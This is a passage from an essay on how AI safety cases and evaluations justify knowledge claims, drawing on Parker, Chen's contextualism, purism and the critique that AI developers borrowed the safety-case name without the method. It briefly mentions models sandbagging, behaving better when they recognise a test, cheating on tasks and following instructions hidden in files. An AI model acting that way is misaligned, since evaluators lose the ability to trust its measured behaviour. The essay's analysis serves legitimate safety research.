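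Another reason the biological cases fit awkwardly is that Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 without claiming to know whether the model was dangerous. One could restate its position as a claim that the model was safe enough with those protections, whatever its abilities, but then most of the evidence would have to be about the protections.

Kaas and Habli can explain why documents for different audiences look so different, even if they all report the same sort of knowledge. They recommend the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, under which a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and gives as much information as the listener needs. By those rules, OpenAI told its readers too little when it reported that Astra never attempted an attack in certain tests without giving the number of tests.

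Their account can be made to fit all eight cases, but this is partly because it is so broad. Weather forecasts and medical diagnoses are also fallible knowledge, but nobody would judge both by the same standard.

### Judging a test by its job

An account by the philosopher of science Wendy Parker explains more of the variation. She argues that people should judge a scientific model by whether it is adequate for a purpose, which only sometimes requires a faithful picture of the world. She writes about models such as computer simulations of storm surges. In AI evaluation, the corresponding tool is usually a test. For example, a practice network stands in for a real company's network, or a novice growing harmless samples stands in for someone making a weapon.

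*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other quantities. They didn't have to decide whether the models were good in general.

According to Parker, adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the model and its subject. Very accurate equations can fail as an explanation if the people who need it can't follow them. A simulation can give good forecasts with one way of estimating the starting conditions and bad ones with another. The adequacy of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon likewise depends on method, since a rule for counting cheating that suits someone tracking progress may mislead someone assessing danger.

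Parker also distinguishes success on one occasion from reliable success in a type of use. METR's inference that Sol could not fully automate AI research may well have succeeded on that occasion, but this is little evidence that the same method would detect a model that departs from the trend.

Her account also makes it harder to judge the parts of a system one by one, because errors in one part may be corrected elsewhere. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it pointed to its monitoring after its audit missed a planted flaw. But a company could excuse any failed test this way, so it should have to show that the other part makes up for the failure, preferably by testing both together.

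Another difficulty arises when one group produces a result and another uses it. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend the adequacy-for-purpose approach to data, which scientists often reuse for new purposes. Wallis, in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor guide when some people generate the data and others use them. METR faces this problem because it can't check whether its time horizon suits the purposes of every investor or official who might cite it, and those users may not know enough about the tasks to check for themselves.

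METR can at least record how it chose the tasks, scored the runs and handled cheating. A later user would still have to argue that the figure suits the new purpose, but could base that argument on the record.

Most of the eight cases fit Parker's pattern. In each, one can ask whether the test, given who uses it and in what circumstances, is likely to give a good enough answer for the decision at hand. But her account doesn't cover which purposes are worth serving. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, was fairly adequate for showing that a required document existed, though showing this did not establish that the aircraft was safe.

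### What "we know it is safe" means

In *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, a paper for NASA, Chen (2025) argues that two people can both be speaking the truth when one says he knows a car is safe and the other says he doesn't. In Chen's example, John buys a car after reading reviews and studying crash-test results. He says he knows it is safe, and his friends agree. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of the car's safety system, says that John doesn't know this and that she doesn't either, because she doesn't fully understand how her part works with the rest of the car.

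Chen's explanation is contextualism, the view that what "know" means depends partly on the situation of the person using the word. "Flat" is a more familiar example, since a driver can truthfully call a road flat while a physicist comparing it with polished glass can truthfully deny it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007, revised August 2026), the features of the speaker's situation that typically matter are how much the speaker has at stake and how prominent doubts are.

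For Chen, a standard of knowledge is the range of ways a claim might be false that someone has to rule out, rather than a level of confidence. John has to rule out the possibility that his car did badly in crash tests. Jeanine also has to rule out an unlikely fault in the way two systems interact. This distinction is useful for AI because two assessors could each be 99% confident that a model can't carry out an attack, even if only one has considered whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

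Chen rejects the view that the relevant standard is that of the person who is said to know, whoever is speaking. On that view, John could know that the car is safe, by his undemanding standard, while Jeanine, who understands the car much better, did not.

The range of possible failures depends on the system as well as the speaker. Chen discusses an aircraft with three computers that back each other up. Like the two checks in the pharmacy example, they give much less protection if they can fail together, as they could if they shared faulty software. Giving each computer different software reduces that danger but creates new ones, because each program interacts with the rest of the aircraft in its own way. Anthropic would face a similar trade-off if it used another company's model, instead of a Claude model, to monitor Claude. The two models might share fewer blind spots, but Anthropic would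 have to test the monitoring again.

Under contextualism, the job of regulation is to get companies and regulators to agree on which failures a company must rule out. Chen thinks regulation can also give ordinary buyers better grounds for saying that a product is safe, provided they have a reasonable idea of what the rules cover. Otherwise it gives them false confidence. A customer who hears that a model complies with the EU's AI Act might assume that officials approved it before release, when in fact the provider judged the risk acceptable.

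Even if contextualism is right, the Nimrod reviewers' claim to know that the aircraft was safe was false by any standard. Low standards can make it easier to know something true, but the aircraft had a fatal flaw and so was not safe.

### Do the stakes change what we know?

The rival view is that higher stakes change what we should do but not what we know. In *Are Folks Purists or Pragmatic Encroachers?*, Wu calls this purism and contrasts it with pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical matters can affect whether somebody knows something. Purists disagree with both pragmatic encroachment and contextualism. Pragmatic encroachment usually concerns the stakes of the person who is said to know, so it is closer to the option Chen rejects than to contextualism.

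Suppose an AI agent tidies files, and the evidence leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will delete one by mistake. The files' owner may say she knows they are safe and start the agent if they are spare copies of holiday photographs, but she should make a backup first if they are a hospital's only patient records. If knowing something is always enough to act on it, needing a backup means that she doesn't know the patient records are safe, even though her evidence is the same in both cases.

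Anyone who accepts fallible knowledge, as Kaas and Habli do, must therefore concede either that knowledge depends on the stakes or that a person can know something and still need to check it before acting.

Purists choose the second option. Boyd (2016), in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, argues that the case for encroachment confuses whether a person knows something with whether they are acting responsibly on their information. Someone who tidies the hospital's files without a backup is acting irresponsibly, and we may mistake that for a lack of knowledge. Lutz (2014), in *The pragmatics of pragmatic encroachment*, uses Grice's rules of conversation to explain why practical circumstances affect our willingness to say that somebody knows. For instance, telling the hospital "I know your files are safe" could suggest that it needn't make a backup. *Pragmatic Encroachment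 and Epistemic Value* accepts that practical matters affect how people form beliefs and conduct inquiries, but denies that they change the standards of knowledge.

Purism fits Richard Jeffrey's reply to Rudner on inductive risk, that scientists should report probabilities and let other people act on them. This seems the better practice for written safety cases. "There is a 14% chance of danger, assuming that the testers brought out the model's full ability" is useful to readers with different stakes, whereas "we know it is safe" leaves them guessing what the writer ruled out. Chen's list of possible failures belongs in the document either way. The philosophers' dispute therefore has less bearing on what a safety case contains than on whether its author should use the word "know" without explanation.

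### Measuring, arguing and certifying

A pluralist would object that all these accounts look for one kind of success where there are at least three. A measurement succeeds if it captures the intended property and others can repeat it. An argument succeeds if it gives good reasons for its conclusion and answers the serious doubts. Certification succeeds if someone with the proper authority applies the rules correctly and fairly.

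The best evidence for this view is that these activities should respond differently to a better idea. If METR finds a better way to score cheating, it should adopt that method and rescore earlier models so that the figures remain comparable. An engineer who discovers a new hazard should revise the safety case, even on the day before a flight. But a regulator that thinks of a stricter test after reading a company's report can't fairly say the company broke the rules by failing it. It can use other powers to deal with the danger, and it can announce the stricter test for future reports.

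Authority also matters in certification in a way it doesn't in measurement. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's rules, only an accountable person may accept the residual risk, whereas official approval would not make METR's figures any more accurate.

The line between measuring and arguing is much less clear. *When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* (Wang, 2026) compares AI methods that solve the equations physicists use for water, heat and other systems. The usual benchmarks score how close a method's answer is to a reference answer. Wang asked instead whether the answer provided enough evidence for a particular scientific claim. The two criteria selected different methods in all three main comparisons.

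Suppose, for example, that a flood will rise to 2.3 metres, and a town needs to know whether it will pass 2 metres. One method predicts 2.2 metres with a valid margin of error of 0.3 metres, so the level could be as low as 1.9 metres. Another predicts 2.7 metres with a margin of 0.6 metres, which puts the level at 2.1 metres or more. The first prediction is closer to the truth, but only the second supports the claim that the water will pass 2 metres.

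In Wang's scheme, whether an output is good evidence depends on the thing under study, the claim, the assumptions and the standard of evidence. A safety argument has the same parts. So a measurement used as evidence is a small argument with a modest claim, and validating it (establishing construct validity) partly means answering doubts about it.

Pluralism is therefore more convincing about certification than about the other practices. But even certification depends on ordinary factual claims, because the AI Office needs to know whether a provider's tests were any good.

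### Did AI developers borrow the name without the method?

If safety cases for aircraft and for AI models are the same kind of thing, safety engineers' methods should apply to AI too. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have mostly adopted the term without the methods. AI developers train a model, test it and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found no serious problem. In aerospace, they point out, a system is safe because engineers worked to reduce danger throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test engines against bird strikes, but such tests are one step among many.

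The charge also concerns why anyone should trust a safety case for AI. Papers recommending safety cases often point to their long use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history supports the recommendation only if AI safety cases use some of the same methods. They also criticise proposals to split the work into separate cases, such as one for a model's initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They want developers to consider, before building a new kind of model, whether people will still be able to follow its reasoning, and to change the training to limit what a model can do with dangerous weapons.

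AI developers can answer that they have to discover many of a trained model's properties. Engineers shape a wing to carry a known load and can calculate much of its behaviour before anybody builds it, but nobody specifies each of a language model's abilities beforehand. Tests after training are often the first chance to learn that an ability exists. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete its hardest simulated attack, but two did.

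Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, give this answer some support, though Habli also helped write the criticism. They recognise that frontier models' advanced capabilities can produce new kinds of hazardous behaviour. They separate "upstream" work on what a general-purpose model can do from "downstream" work on a particular product in a particular setting. The Nimrod and Waymo cases are downstream, because each covers a vehicle that could be examined doing a known job. Most of the other cases are upstream, so there is no single job from which to work out the hazards.

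Habli and colleagues propose making the argument about a general model one part of a larger argument about the whole system, including the people who use it and the ethical trade-offs involved. A hospital using an AI model would then draw on the developer's tests without treating them as proof that its own service was safe.

The need for discovery explains why AI developers rely so heavily on testing, but they still have to examine their own decisions, including their choice of training tasks, the graders that reward success and the controls on the sandbox. For example, Anthropic mistakenly exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the software that assigns rewards during training, which weakened evidence that the company later wanted to use. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs are a step towards what Feakins and colleagues want.

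The contrast with aircraft is also less sharp than they suggest. The Nimrod's designers missed the overflow route, and its fuel leaks were discovered in service. Both fields need to design carefully and look for problems afterwards, but AI developers can predict less from the design, so they depend more on what they find later.

Neither side can rely too heavily on the record of older industries, because the evidence that safety cases work there is also inconclusive, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge. How useful safety cases are for AI depends more on whether they help people find mistakes than on how closely they follow tradition.

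### Moving one result between uses

Suppose researchers test an AI agent on 300 filing tasks, and it never deletes a file outside the folder it is working on. Its predecessor deleted such files in 12 of the same tasks. By the zero-failure rule, the new agent's true rate of these deletions is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The researchers can report an improvement that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

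The developer now wants to cite this result in its case for selling the agent to small businesses, and later as evidence of legal compliance. Each new use of the same result needs premises that the previous one did not.

| Use | What the result should help to show | New premises |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The new agent makes this mistake less often than the old one on tasks of this kind | The scoring program notices every deletion. The tasks are a fair sample of their kind. Both agents had the same tools and instructions. |
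| Release | The service is safe enough for small businesses | Customers' tasks resemble the test tasks. The version on sale is the one that researchers tested. It doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. Attackers can't trick it through instructions hidden in a file. Backups work. Someone with the authority to do so has accepted the remaining losses. |
| Compliance | The developer has met its legal duties for this risk | The law covers this model and this kind of harm. The test meets the required standard. Outside evaluators took part, or an exception applies. The report was complete, on time and up to date. |

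Releasing the agent also changes the numbers. The test can't rule out a rate of just under 1%, which would mean almost 1,000 wrong deletions a day if customers give the agent 100,000 tasks a day. It would take about 300,000 clean runs to show by testing alone that there would be less than one a day. If backups recovered all but one in 500 of the deleted files, regardless of how the agent failed, the upper limit would be about two permanent losses a day. Most of the reassurance would then come from the backups, which the researchers never tested.

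In Parker's terms, a direct test has become an indirect one. The researchers sampled the kind of task their claim was about, but the developer is using those tasks as stand-ins for other people's work and has to argue that the differences don't matter. It could rely less on that argument by running a trial with real customers and extra backups.

An argument for compliance keeps most of the premises of an argument for release, since the EU's Code requires the developer to justify the remaining risk. But some of the premises it adds are unrelated to safety. A late report or a missing summary of training data may break the rules without making the agent any more dangerous.

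Results produced for a regulator can't always be reused in research either. To inform a regulator, testers might spend weeks trying to make the agent delete files, because determined attackers would. If it eventually does, that is useful evidence about safety. But a researcher couldn't fairly compare this result with that of an older agent that faced only 300 ordinary tasks.

### Choosing the purpose afterwards

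If a test only has to be adequate for a purpose, a developer might wait for the result and then choose a purpose that suits it. Suppose the filing agent never deleted the wrong file but sent confidential documents to strangers in nine tasks. The developer could say the test was for accidental deletion and report a perfect score.

Chance alone makes this tempting. Imagine a developer that can describe its test in ten different ways, and that a worthless product has a 5% chance of looking good under each. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is

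1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. Related purposes would reduce the figure, but it would still be well above 5%.

Wang avoids this by fixing the claims, assumptions and standards of evidence before judging the methods. Each result then supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it unknown. Hong and colleagues similarly chose the main outcome of their laboratory trial before it began, so they could not switch to a more favourable one when the AI group did no better. A company that changes a threshold, as Anthropic did when it reworded its definition of help with novel weapons, should say what results it had at the time.

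Changing the purpose of an evaluation can be honest. Parker suggests that if scientists can't tell whether a climate model is adequate for precise predictions, they can ask whether it is adequate for showing what might happen, which is a sensible retreat to a weaker claim. Similarly, a developer can say that its test is good for comparing two agents but can't show that either is safe to sell. If it still wants to release an agent, it needs evidence that supports release, because the decision determines what the evidence has to show, however the test is described.

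A developer that fixes the purpose of a test in advance should still take surprises seriously. If the agent leaks documents during a test of deletion, the developer should report the leaks and treat them as a possible danger, even though nobody planned to measure them. Unexpected good news calls for more caution, so a reassuring pattern found only by searching through the results needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

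These rules work only if outsiders can see what the developer planned and compare it with what the developer did. Navaie proposes a code for AI safety research that would make claims easier to check, without certifying that any system is safe. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person assessed the papers, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check is still only about 28%.
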